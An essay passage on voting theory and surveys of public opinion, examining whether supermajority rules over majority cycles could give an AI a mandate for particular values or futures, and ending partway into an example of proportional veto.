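In high dimensions, an outcome that is unbeaten at 64 per cent is unlikely to be anybody's first choice. Suppose that opinion follows the same bell curve on each of ten unrelated dimensions. The core at 64 per cent is a ball around the mean with a radius of 0.36 standard deviations. Of 8.2 billion people, only about 70 would have a favourite inside it. Some alternative would beat a typical person's favourite with about 99.9 per cent of the vote. In *Half-space depth of log-concave probability measures*, Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022) proved more generally that the share of votes a voter's favourite can count on against any alternative, averaged over all voters, shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Giving an AI one person's values, however ordinary that person seemed, would therefore be very different from giving it the mean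 voter's.

The mean voter's favourite does not have the support of 64 per cent against every rival either. As in one dimension, a supermajority winner would have to be the exact favourite of many voters. Nagy and colleagues report a bound which implies that, at this quota, it must be the exact favourite of at least 28 per cent of voters if preferences are Euclidean and all nearby policies are available. When opinion has a smooth density, hardly anyone shares an exact favourite, so the smoothness that guarantees an unbeaten outcome also rules out a supermajority winner.

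A proposal that no alternative can beat under a 64 per cent rule may still fail to get 64 per cent support over the baseline. In the lopsided electorate above, the mean voter wants to spend 10 per cent of humanity's wealth on space. No other figure can get 64 per cent of the vote against this one, although about 62 per cent of voters would rather spend 9.5 per cent. But only about 61 per cent prefer spending 10 per cent to spending nothing.

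## How likely cycles are in large electorates

Nakamura's and Greenberg's quotas guarantee a nonempty core even in the least favourable electorate, which may never exist. Estimating how often the core would actually be empty requires an assumption about how people's rankings are distributed, and the estimate varies enormously with that assumption.

### Rankings drawn at random

Theorists usually begin with the impartial culture model, in which every voter picks one of the possible rankings at random, independently of everyone else. Ignoring ties, there are six ways to rank three alternatives, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Twelve of these, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the share rises towards 8.77 per cent.

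*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) lists the chance that no alternative beats all the others when the electorate is very large and ballots are longer.

| Alternatives | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.6% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 36.9% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

With three alternatives, cycles are less common than they would be if the pairwise votes were unrelated. The three votes can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so if all eight were equally likely, a quarter of elections would have no winner. But someone who ranks A above B has a two-thirds chance of also ranking A above C, so an alternative that wins one of its two votes will probably win the other.

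*Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with each alternative added and tends to zero. It is about 9 per cent for 100 alternatives, and about 1 per cent for the 1,024 versions of a text with ten optional clauses. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (Pittel, 2025) proves that the chance still tends to zero when the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of alternatives.

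### A few voters and many alternatives

When people rate a language model's responses, the alternatives (possible responses) usually outnumber the voters (raters). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), accepted by the Annals of Statistics, studies this case. It proves that with three or more voters, the chance of at least one majority cycle among *m* alternatives is at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*m*), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants, so the chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as *m* grows.

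With three voters, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Any three responses have a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate trios, and the chance that none of these is a cycle is 0.944 to the power of 100, or about 0.3 per cent.

A cycle among some responses is harmless if another response beats them all, but Liu and colleagues found that such a winner also becomes very unlikely as the number of responses, *m*, grows. With a fixed number of voters *n*, its probability shrinks roughly in proportion to *m* raised to the power 1 − *n*/⌈*n*/2⌉, where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half of *n*, rounded up. This is 1/√*m* for three voters, 1/*m*^(2/3) for five, and 1/*m* for any even number. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, had already established the rate for odd numbers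 of voters under impartial culture. For three voters the probability is close to 2.78/√*m*, so with 10,000 responses there is a winner about 3 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues showed that the rate also holds when some responses are more popular than others. In their model, each response has a weight. A voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on until every response is ranked. Equal weights give the impartial culture, but the rate holds as long as the ratio between the largest and smallest weights stays below some fixed limit. If one response has ten times the weight of every other, each voter has a 10 in 11 chance of preferring it to any given rival. Even so, about one rival in 43 will beat it in a vote of three people, and among 10,000 rivals at least one almost certainly will.

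Their paper also shows how cycles affect reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on a reward model, a program that gives each response a score for the training to maximise. Liu and colleagues require only that when a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. They proved that if there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A's score would have to be higher than itself. If there is no cycle, one can rank the responses so that each comes above every response it beats, then assign scores in that order.

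Standard training can go wrong even without a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two people rank three responses 1, 2, 3 and three people rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, but response 1 has the best average rank, so the reward model scores it highest. Liu and colleagues prefer to train directly on the pairwise preferences, as Nash learning from human feedback does.

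Their conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences is sound for a few raters with largely independent tastes. Whether it applies to a vote of all humanity depends on how the number of voters compares with the number of alternatives. The response with ten times the weight of each rival nearly always loses to at least one of them when there are three voters and 10,000 rivals. With billions of voters, however, it gets about 91 per cent of the vote against every rival, so it is a supermajority winner at a quota of 90 per cent.

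### Eight billion random rankings

With three voters, even the narrowest majority is two-thirds of the vote. With 8 billion voters who rank at random, about 95 per cent of pairwise votes would end within 0.0011 percentage points of an even split. The typical margin would be around 70,000 votes. Simple majority rule would still produce many cycles, but they would all consist of majorities about this narrow, and a quota slightly above half would remove them.

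Hoeffding's bound limits the probability that the average of many independent random results will stray far from its expected value. If *n* people vote at random between two alternatives, the chance that a given alternative gets at least ½ + *t* of the vote is no more than e^(−2*nt*²). For 51 per cent of 8 billion voters, *t* is 0.01 and the bound is e^(−1,600,000), a decimal point followed by nearly 695,000 zeros. Even at a quota of 50.01 per cent, the chance is below e^(−160).

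Chance majorities become more likely as the ballot gets longer. With *m* alternatives, the probability that any given one loses to some rival at 51 per cent is at most *m* × e^(−1,600,000), so the ballot would need at least about e^(1,600,000) entries before a particular alternative was likely to lose. An empty core is also extremely unlikely on a shorter ballot, because every alternative would have to lose. A 51 per cent majority between some pair of alternatives could appear on a shorter ballot, because there are about *m*² ways to pick a winner and a loser, but that would still take about e^(800,000) alternatives. On any ballot shorter than that, the core at 51 per cent would almost certainly contain every alternative. For a two-thirds quota, the 1.6 million in the exponent becomes about 444 million.

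There are that many possible worlds if one counts every detail. About 2.3 million yes-or-no questions have e^(1,600,000) combinations of answers, fewer than the number of possible 290-kilobyte files. One yes-or-no fact about each living person would give more worlds than the two-thirds figure as well. But it makes little sense to assume that people rank such worlds at random. Nearly everyone would rank two worlds that differ only in what one stranger had for breakfast next to each other, or as tied, whereas in the model each voter places them independently. On any ballot that people could read, chance alone would never produce a 51 per cent majority.

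An electorate with patternless preferences would never produce a supermajority winner, and no plan would win the support of 51 per cent of voters over the status quo. If people's wishes for the future were this patternless, a supermajority rule would leave every option unbeaten and give an AI no mandate for any of them.

### How fast cycles disappear as the quota rises

Impartial culture assumes that opinion is almost evenly divided. Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, allowed for lopsided electorates by treating every way of dividing the voters among the *m*! possible rankings as equally likely, so that one ranking might have 40 per cent of the voters and another almost none. They proved that when the quota is a share *q* of the voters, the chance of a cycle is at most *m*! × ((1 − *q*)/0.4714)^(*m*!). Once the quota is above about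 53 per cent, this bound shrinks very quickly as alternatives are added, and Balasko and Crès concluded that cycles are then rare.

MacIver points out that the bound is uninformative for short ballots. At a quota of 54 per cent, it is about 5 for three alternatives, 13 for four and 6 for five, all above 1, the maximum for any probability. It becomes useful at six alternatives, where it is 0.000016. His simulations cover some of the shorter ballots. With three alternatives, about 6 per cent of electorates have a majority cycle, and about a quarter of those cycles remain at a 54 per cent quota. Getting the chance of a cycle below one in a thousand requires a quota of about 59 per cent for three alternatives and 57 per cent for four.

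A longer ballot makes cycles rarer here, although it made them more common at simple majority. This is because the share of voters who prefer one alternative to another is found by adding up the shares of half the possible rankings, and the number of rankings grows very quickly as alternatives are added. Random variations in the shares of millions of rankings cancel out, just as the random choices of millions of voters do.

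| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Typical distance of a pairwise vote from 50% (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 19 points |
| 4 | 24 | 10 points |
| 5 | 120 | 4.5 points |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.03 points |

With seven alternatives, a 54 per cent majority for any alternative over another is already very rare. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, analysed the same model by relating votes to the medians of random samples. He found that cycles become rare at every quota above one half, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare", meaning that the group seldom prefers one alternative to another. At exactly one half, where the group nearly always has a preference, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of alternatives grows.

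So the low probability of cycles in this model is not evidence that a supermajority could agree on anything. MacIver adds that real populations do not resemble a uniform distribution, and that someone may choose the alternatives to manipulate the electorate.

### Emptying the core at a high quota

Patterned disagreement can empty the core at a high quota even when random disagreement cannot. A Condorcet winner is least likely under the rotating cycle described earlier, with each voter's ranking starting at a random point on the circle. Some theorists had thought that impartial culture was the worst case, but Sauermann proved otherwise. With three alternatives and 101 voters, the rotating cycle produces a Condorcet winner in fewer than one in a thousand elections, compared with about 91 per cent under impartial culture. A larger electorate makes a Condorcet winner even less likely, because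 the majorities settle closer to two-thirds, or to 1 − 1/*m* with *m* alternatives.

A circular ordering can produce a cycle even if only some people share it, because people who rank at random cancel one another out. Suppose that part of a very large electorate is spread evenly around the circle and everyone else ranks at random. The next table shows how large that part must be for every alternative to lose to another.

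| Quota | 3 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 1,024 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Two-thirds | 100% | 42% | 33% |
| 75% | Impossible | 63% | 50% |
| 90% | Impossible | 100% | 80% |

At a 51 per cent quota, a small organised minority is enough to create a cycle when everyone else ranks the alternatives at random. At two-thirds, a cycle requires at least a third of the voters to depart from random ranking, whatever pattern they follow, because a challenger gets only half of the random votes. A shared preference can also produce a winner. If a third of the voters put the same alternative first and the rest rank at random, that alternative gets two-thirds of the vote against every rival. At a high quota, the likelihood of a cycle therefore depends less on how diverse people's wishes are than on how the wishes that do not cancel out combine.

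### Cycles in real elections

Real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which more than 400,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, where the cycle vanished after they corrected for groups under-represented in the survey. If voters instead ranked nine alternatives at random, as impartial culture assumes, there would be no Condorcet winner 45 per cent of the time.

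Cycles also appear to be rare in ballots from real elections. Foley and Maskin (2025) report that among 185 American ranked-choice elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices, all but two had a Condorcet winner. If the voters had ranked at random, at least 16 would probably have lacked one. In New South Wales, all but one of 155 similar elections had one.

Sampling error does not explain the result. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 was the Condorcet winner, but among 938 respondents it beat the conservative VVD by only 15, and the VVD beat the Greens by only 8. Even with such small margins, there was still reliably a winner when Barbaro and Kurella resampled the answers. A cycle could arise if the Greens overtook D66 and the other two results stayed the same, or if the Greens overtook the VVD while the VVD overtook D66. Barbaro and Kurella examined the second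 possibility. Only about 5 per cent of voters ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, the order that would push both results that way, because few people put the party in the middle last.

This is an approximate form of single-peakedness, and it seems to be the main reason cycles are so rare. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, a party's distance from the voter on a left–right scale accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. But they needed two dimensions to describe the ratings in 34 per cent of the elections, and three in another 49 per cent. So there can still be a winner despite moderate multidimensional disagreement, at least when there are no more than nine parties and one division dominates.

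Other kinds of votes produce a Condorcet winner less often. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found one in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 74 per cent of 22,309 internet polls. Small polls, where ties are common, probably explain part of the difference. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service and found a winner in 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. But size may not explain all of it. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined a varied collection of rankings, including sports results, and found a winner in 86 per cent of cases overall but in only 37 per cent of the rankings of cities. Scholars have also identified apparent cycles in legislative votes on versions of a bill, and Harrison-Trainor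 mentions examples from the United States, Sweden and Norway.

A vote on the future of humanity, or on a text of values for an AI, might resemble these cases more than a national election. National elections have few parties and candidates, and these have usually spent years placing themselves on a scale that voters know. Foley and Maskin note that the voting system affects who decides to run. Possible futures have no established order from left to right, and people who agree about space settlement may disagree about genetic choice and wilderness.

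Even if cycles are rare, a ballot with many options can contain a large number of them. Barbaro and Kurella found cycles in 5 of 8,099 trios of parties, or 0.06 per cent. The 1,024 versions of a ten-clause text form about 178 million trios, so at the same rate about 110,000 would be cycles. There could still be a winner, because the cycles could all be among the versions it beats, but one could no longer assume that the majority preferences formed a consistent ranking.

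Even if the electoral evidence did transfer, it would support only one half of a supermajority mandate, the non-empty core. A Condorcet winner is in the core at every quota above one half, so elections like these would almost never have an empty core. But their winners often win narrowly. In the German survey of 2013, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 respondents to 772, or 50.9 per cent of those with a preference, so they would not be a supermajority winner even at a quota of 51 per cent. D66 would also fall short, because only 342 of the 938 Dutch respondents, or 36 per cent, preferred it to the VVD, while 327 preferred the VVD and the rest had no preference between the two.

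## What surveys show about disagreement over futures and AI behaviour

Cycles are rare in real elections, but voters in those elections choose between parties and candidates, not between possible worlds or sets of values for an AI. Several groups of researchers have asked people about such worlds and values. Most of their questions concern a single option or a single pair of options, so the answers show how large the majorities are but not whether those majorities form a cycle.

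### Preferred futures

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reported answers from 14,866 people, who could choose among twelve futures described in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The respondents were volunteers, though, and they answered years before most people had used a chatbot.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a much newer survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Respondents imagined a time when AI handles most tasks, and chose between two societies. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central to life. The jobs society got 52 per cent and the income society 39 per cent. The jobs society led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47 to 41 per cent in North America.

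Many people who chose jobs wanted purpose and company, while others feared what people would do with free time. When respondents rated one another's reasons, 75 per cent of those in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would lead to laziness and decadence, but only 10 per cent of Buddhist respondents did. If respondents could also choose a society that offered purpose and company without paid work, the majority for jobs might therefore split, and a vote between two options cannot show this.

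The same respondents seemed to contradict themselves about public services. If AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent would want their community compensated with free services such as healthcare and education, and 10 per cent with cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 per cent wanted cash paid directly to people, and only 9 per cent wanted government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56 per cent distrusted their own government. If so, "services" and "cash" are too vague to put on a ballot, because people rank them differently depending on who would be in charge.

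The organisation recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and two-thirds of them were under 35. The organisation describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll.

An AI researcher who began polling Americans online in 2025, with a few hundred respondents per poll, found larger majorities on some questions. Asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health if they could change their minds later, 66 per cent said yes and 14 per cent said no. Building superintelligent AI was a bad idea according to 75 per cent and a good one according to 6 per cent. On settling space, 37 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent were against, and nearly half had no firm view.

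With so many people undecided, the result of a supermajority vote can depend on whether the quota includes them. Space settlement has the support of 37 per cent of everyone, but 70 per cent of those with a view. It would pass a two-thirds vote if the undecided abstained, but would fall far short if the quota were two-thirds of the whole population.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. The researcher was surprised that so few people liked the idea of a world without scarcity, and tried three wordings.

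| What everyone would have | In favour | Opposed | In favour, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good life and free choice of work, with robots doing the rest | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| The same, with goods conjured up by magic | 38% | 34% | 53% |
| Ten times their present income, after inflation | 39% | 19% | 67% |

With samples of this size, chance could move each figure by four to seven percentage points. That is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two versions, but the true share behind the 66 per cent could easily be above or below two-thirds. What people want for themselves is also a poor guide to what they would vote to make everyone's goal. Although 66 per cent would choose to live forever, only 35 per cent thought that technology to extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, and another 35 per cent thought it should not.

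The long-running World Values Survey is the best recent source for comparing countries. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional data from its latest round. In that round, 40,960 people in 24 countries answered a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of those with a view, 57.4 per cent called it good. The figure was about 47 per cent when counting everyone, including people who had never heard of AI.

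Flanders and Nungsari then sorted respondents into eleven groups with similar values and social positions, ignoring their opinions of AI. The share who called AI good ranged from 49.1 per cent in a group of religious social traditionalists to 62.2 per cent in a group of secular individualists. But differences between groups accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in answers, and the rest was among people in the same group.

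Dividing humanity into like-minded communities that vote separately would hardly increase majorities on this question. In four of the eleven groups, at least 60 per cent of those with a view called AI good, but no group reached two-thirds. When Flanders and Nungsari regrouped people using equal samples from each country, the most favourable group just passed two-thirds, but group differences explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. The 24 countries are not a representative sample of the world, and "good or bad for humanity" is a much vaguer question than a choice between two futures.

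### What people ask of an AI

People may find it easier to say how an AI should behave than what world it should create. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model, usually in a few sentences. Truthfulness was requested by 49 per cent of people, while each other value, such as friendliness, usefulness or politeness, was requested by fewer than a quarter.

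These figures count what people thought to write down, not how they would vote, so someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it. Nobody asked for an untruthful AI, so a direct vote on truthfulness would probably be close to unanimous. But people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear every side and judge for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness had suppressed. All of them could vote for a clause requiring truthfulness and then disagree about whether a given answer violated it.

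People disagreed openly about other requests. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to, 33 per cent did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the AI will say or do, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that their sample consisted of English-speaking crowdworkers, with few from poorer countries. Classifying the answers also took judgment, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately.

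OpenAI found broader agreement when it asked people about finished responses. In the survey behind *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers per prompt for up to 20 prompts. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

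This does not mean that 80 per cent of people approve of the Model Spec, which participants never had to read. The model that applied the spec had also been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have interpreted vague passages in ways people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged differences in behaviour without weighing principles against each other. For example, someone might want an AI to write erotica for adults without having considered how the AI would protect children.

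The range of answers a survey offers affects how much disagreement it can find. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. One answer was an ordinary response from a language model. The other three differed in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to self-expression.

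In every country, people's average scores formed a single hump around the balanced position, though many people scored far from it in every direction. A single hump is encouraging for a 64 per cent rule, because Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem applies only when opinion does not form separate clusters. But averaging can itself produce a hump. Someone who chose the traditional answer half the time and the secular answer half the time would get the same score as someone who always chose the balanced one, and people who answered at random would also tend to score near the middle. So the scores do not show that most people would accept a compromise on any particular question.

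Zhang and colleagues also found that 21 language models all leaned towards secular values and self-expression when they answered in English. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average. When they asked for four answers with diverse values, the average rose to 60 per cent. A survey that offers people only the usual answers could therefore miss a large disagreement.

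### Ten trade-offs between values

A survey has to make people's values conflict to show what they would give up. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, did this with five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each of the ten pairs had its own scenario, with two ways for an AI to respond and a stated drawback or risk for each. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day and asks for a letter resigning immediately. The AI can write it at once, out of respect for the user's autonomy, or first talk through the user's finances and prospects, which counts as helpfulness.

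The 1,649 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, including at least 100 from each of five political groups. They answered every question twice, with the options in a different order. Mitic and colleagues counted only those who made the same choice both times, which excluded between 11.5 and 26.7 per cent. The last column below is a new calculation that treats those who changed their answer as supporting neither side.

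| Values in conflict | Majority choice | Share of consistent answers | Changed their answer | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and equity (a satirical sketch) | Autonomy | 74.4% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Helpfulness and honesty | Honesty | 71.6% | 15.3% | 61% |
| Helpfulness and autonomy (a resignation letter) | Helpfulness | 64.1% | 11.5% | 57% |
| Honesty and autonomy (refusing chemotherapy) | Honesty | 61.8% | 16.2% | 52% |
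| Safety and equity | Safety | 57.5% | 17.5% | 47% |
| Safety and helpfulness | Safety | 57.3% | 19.8% | 46% |
| Honesty and equity | Honesty | 56.5% | 26.7% | 41% |
| Safety and autonomy (improving a drone) | Autonomy | 54.8% | 21.5% | 43% |
| Safety and honesty | Honesty | 53.2% | 18.9% | 43% |
| Helpfulness and equity | Helpfulness | 52.2% | 17.8% | 43% |

The people who changed their answers were probably torn rather than careless, because they typically spent longer on those questions than on the others. The scenarios with the most changed answers also took people the longest. If being torn makes voters reluctant to support a change, they could make a policy more stable, as in Crès and Tvede's model.

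Taken at face value, the table contains a cycle in which safety beats helpfulness, helpfulness beats autonomy, and autonomy beats safety. Honesty would still be the Condorcet winner because it beats all four of the other values, though its narrowest victory is only 53.2 per cent. Safety leads when each participant is counted by their most frequently chosen value. It came first for 32.6 per cent of people, followed by honesty at 22.6, autonomy at 19.2, helpfulness at 18.1 and equity at 7.6.

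But this is not a cycle in the voting-theory sense, because the alternatives changed from one vote to the next. "Autonomy" meant letting an adult quit a job in one scenario and helping to improve a drone with possible military uses in another. A person can sensibly reject the first and accept the second. Only 504 participants were consistent on all ten pairs, and 22.6 per cent of them made choices that fitted a single ranking of the five values. Random choices would fit one 11.7 per cent of the time. Most people seem to have no fixed ranking of these values, so asking them to rank the five in the abstract might be a poor guide to what they would want in practice.

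People's priorities also did not line up along one dimension, the case in which a core is easiest to guarantee. Mitic and colleagues found that the first principal component, the single direction along which priorities varied most, accounted for 35 per cent of the variation. Each person's priorities were five shares adding up to 100 per cent, which can vary in four independent directions, so an even spread would put 25 per cent of the variation in each. With four dimensions, Greenberg's guarantee requires a quota above 80 per cent. Opinion may be somewhat closer to one-dimensional than this suggests, because each person's priorities were estimated from about ten choices, and errors in the estimates look like extra dimensions.

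Political identity barely predicted which value a person put first. As in the World Values Survey, most of the disagreement was within familiar groups rather than between them.

### How many choices a quota would settle

Four of the ten trade-offs have a winner at a quota of 60 per cent, two at 67 per cent, and none at 75 per cent. These counts exclude participants who changed their answer. If the quota applied to all participants and those who changed their answer abstained, two trade-offs would have a winner at 60 per cent and none at 67. If they instead split evenly between the options, three would have a winner at 60 per cent and two at 67.

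The Collective Intelligence Project found similar results. On eight of its questions about what should happen, a majority chose the same answer. Four of these majorities reached 60 per cent, two reached 67 and none reached 75. In the largest, 69 per cent wanted a large representative council to govern a global AI fund once the fund had grown to full size.

A quota that settles few choices leaves many outcomes possible. Suppose the ten scenarios became ten clauses in a text of values for an AI, each specifying the response it should give in cases of that kind. The text would have 1,024 possible versions. If people voted on amendments as they answered in the survey, then for some versions, no amendment changing a single clause would pass.

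| Quota | Clauses with a winning answer | Versions that no single-clause amendment can defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | 4 | 64 |
| 67% | 2 | 256 |
| 75% | 0 | 1,024 |

With a 67 per cent threshold, the vote settles only the clause on satire and the one on helpfulness and honesty. The drafter can choose either answer in each of the other eight, and nobody can gather enough votes to change it. With a 75 per cent threshold, the drafter can choose either answer in all ten. None of these versions is a supermajority winner, even at 60 per cent. The version with the majority's answer in every clause would get only 52.2 per cent against one that switched the clause on helpfulness and equity.

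An amendment that changed several clauses at once might still defeat some of the versions in the table, because it could unite people who each dislike one part of it but like the rest. The ten percentages are not enough to tell whether this would happen, because they don't show which answers came from the same people or how much those people cared about each one.

### Why separate percentages do not reveal a core

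Questions about one option at a time are even less informative. In the earlier example of 100 voters, 90 preferred each of the three plans to the status quo, yet the plans formed a cycle, so the core was empty at simple majority. Suppose instead that those 90 voters all ranked the plans A, B, C, with the status quo last, and the other ten put the status quo first and then A, B, C. A pollster who asked about each plan separately would again find 90 per cent in favour of each, but A would now beat every rival with at least 90 votes.

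A question that offers several options can reveal part of the core, because people who put an option first will not vote to replace it. The Collective Intelligence Project asked how to choose the members of the council for a global AI fund. Of those asked, 48 per cent chose expertise, 34 per cent elections and 11 per cent government appointment. At most 66 per cent could prefer another method to elections, and at most 52 per cent could prefer another method to expertise, so both are certain to be in the core at a quota of 67 per cent. Government appointment might therefore be in the core too, depending on how supporters of the other methods rank it.

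First choices alone do not determine whether expertise would win 60 per cent of a direct vote against elections. Expertise was the first choice of 48 per cent, and 18 per cent chose neither, so its support could be anywhere from 48 to 66 per cent. First choices also do not determine whether there is a cycle, because that depends on how people rank the options they did not choose.

To find a cycle or the whole core, researchers need the same population to vote on every pair from a fixed set of options. The simplest way to get these votes is to have the same people rank all the options. One set of rankings of ten futures covers all 45 pairs. Researchers can also use the rankings to test any quota, see what changes when an option is removed, and check whether the options fall into an order that makes preferences roughly single-peaked. Including the status quo in the list would also measure baseline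 approval.

OpenAI's survey has this form for AI responses, because everyone who saw a prompt ranked the same four answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the same participants that also records why they liked or disliked an answer. Participants rated criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10, with negative scores for things the AI should avoid, and could add their own. After unusable entries were removed, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained.

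Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, people gave positive scores both to leaving out religious commentary and to explaining the Islamic context. To get a usable standard, Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Its apparent consensus is therefore partly a result of how they selected the criteria.

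In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the order of the crowd's average rankings about 75 per cent of the time. Average rankings were easier to predict than individual preferences, as one would expect if people disagree a good deal.

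Researchers could look for cycles in the rankings, but with about 17 people per prompt, many of the results would be due to chance. A two-thirds majority of 17 is 12 votes. If 17 people choose between two answers by tossing coins, one side gets at least 12 votes about 14 per cent of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so chance alone would produce an average of nearly one such majority per prompt.

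The dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their survey has similar limits. It contains 233,319 comparisons, but people chose only their favourite of four answers, and just 2,582 prompts have choices from ten or more people. If ten people chose between two options at random, seven or more would agree about a third of the time. Rankings of the same few options by several hundred people would be better evidence about supermajorities than thousands of prompts with a dozen people each.

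### Agreement about what to avoid

The largest majorities in these surveys tend to be against something. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on what to aim for once AI can match human abilities, suggests that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. It describes several rival aims, including a world where different communities pursue their own ideals and anyone can leave, a long period of reflection before any permanent choice, and a bargain that divides the universe between humans and AIs. The essay offers no survey data for this suggestion, but some of the findings above fit it.

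The 75 per cent of Americans who thought building superintelligence was a bad idea is the only figure above that reaches a three-quarters quota as a share of everyone asked. Among the people who wrote instructions for an AI, 265 did not want it to push its own views or be biased, and only 12 wanted it to take a position and influence users. General principles also had wide support. Nobody opposed truthfulness, and OpenAI found high agreement on honesty and fairness. The majorities in Mitic and colleagues' trade-offs were much smaller.

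Part of this difference comes from the questions. Truthfulness is easy to endorse when no other value is at stake, but Mitic and colleagues wrote every scenario so that either choice meant giving something up. OpenAI likewise picked prompts on which it expected people to differ. Nobody has measured how often an AI in ordinary use faces conflicts as hard as these, so the surveys may exaggerate both the agreement on principles and the disagreement in practice. A fairer test would be to ask the same people about a principle on its own, and then in several scenarios where following it requires different sacrifices.

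People also disagree about what to avoid. Some of those who wrote instructions see guardrails as a way to prevent harm, while others see them as censorship. Among Americans, 75 per cent opposed building a more powerful AI when the question described it as superintelligent, but 69 per cent did when the question described an AI that improves itself, even though such an AI might well become superintelligent.

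Even so, the pattern is plausible, and it matches Yudkowsky's view that keeping humanity out of a few futures needs less consensus than steering it into a particular one. Its effect on the core is modest. If 75 per cent of voters prefer some other future to a particular disaster, a 75 per cent quota removes the disaster from the core, but the remaining futures are no easier to choose between. The Americans who thought superintelligence a bad idea might want a permanent ban, a delay until it is safer, or weaker AI under strict rules. The poll did not include a ranking of these options, and a majority that opposes one option may not agree on an alternative.

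## Giving minorities a proportional veto

Under a supermajority rule, a group of voters can block either every change or none. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, any 34 people can block every change to the status quo, while 33 people cannot block even the one they fear most. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed letting every group block a share of the alternatives roughly equal to its share of the voters.

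Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, introduce the idea with 100 people and three alternatives.

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | a | b | c |
| 40 | b | c | a |

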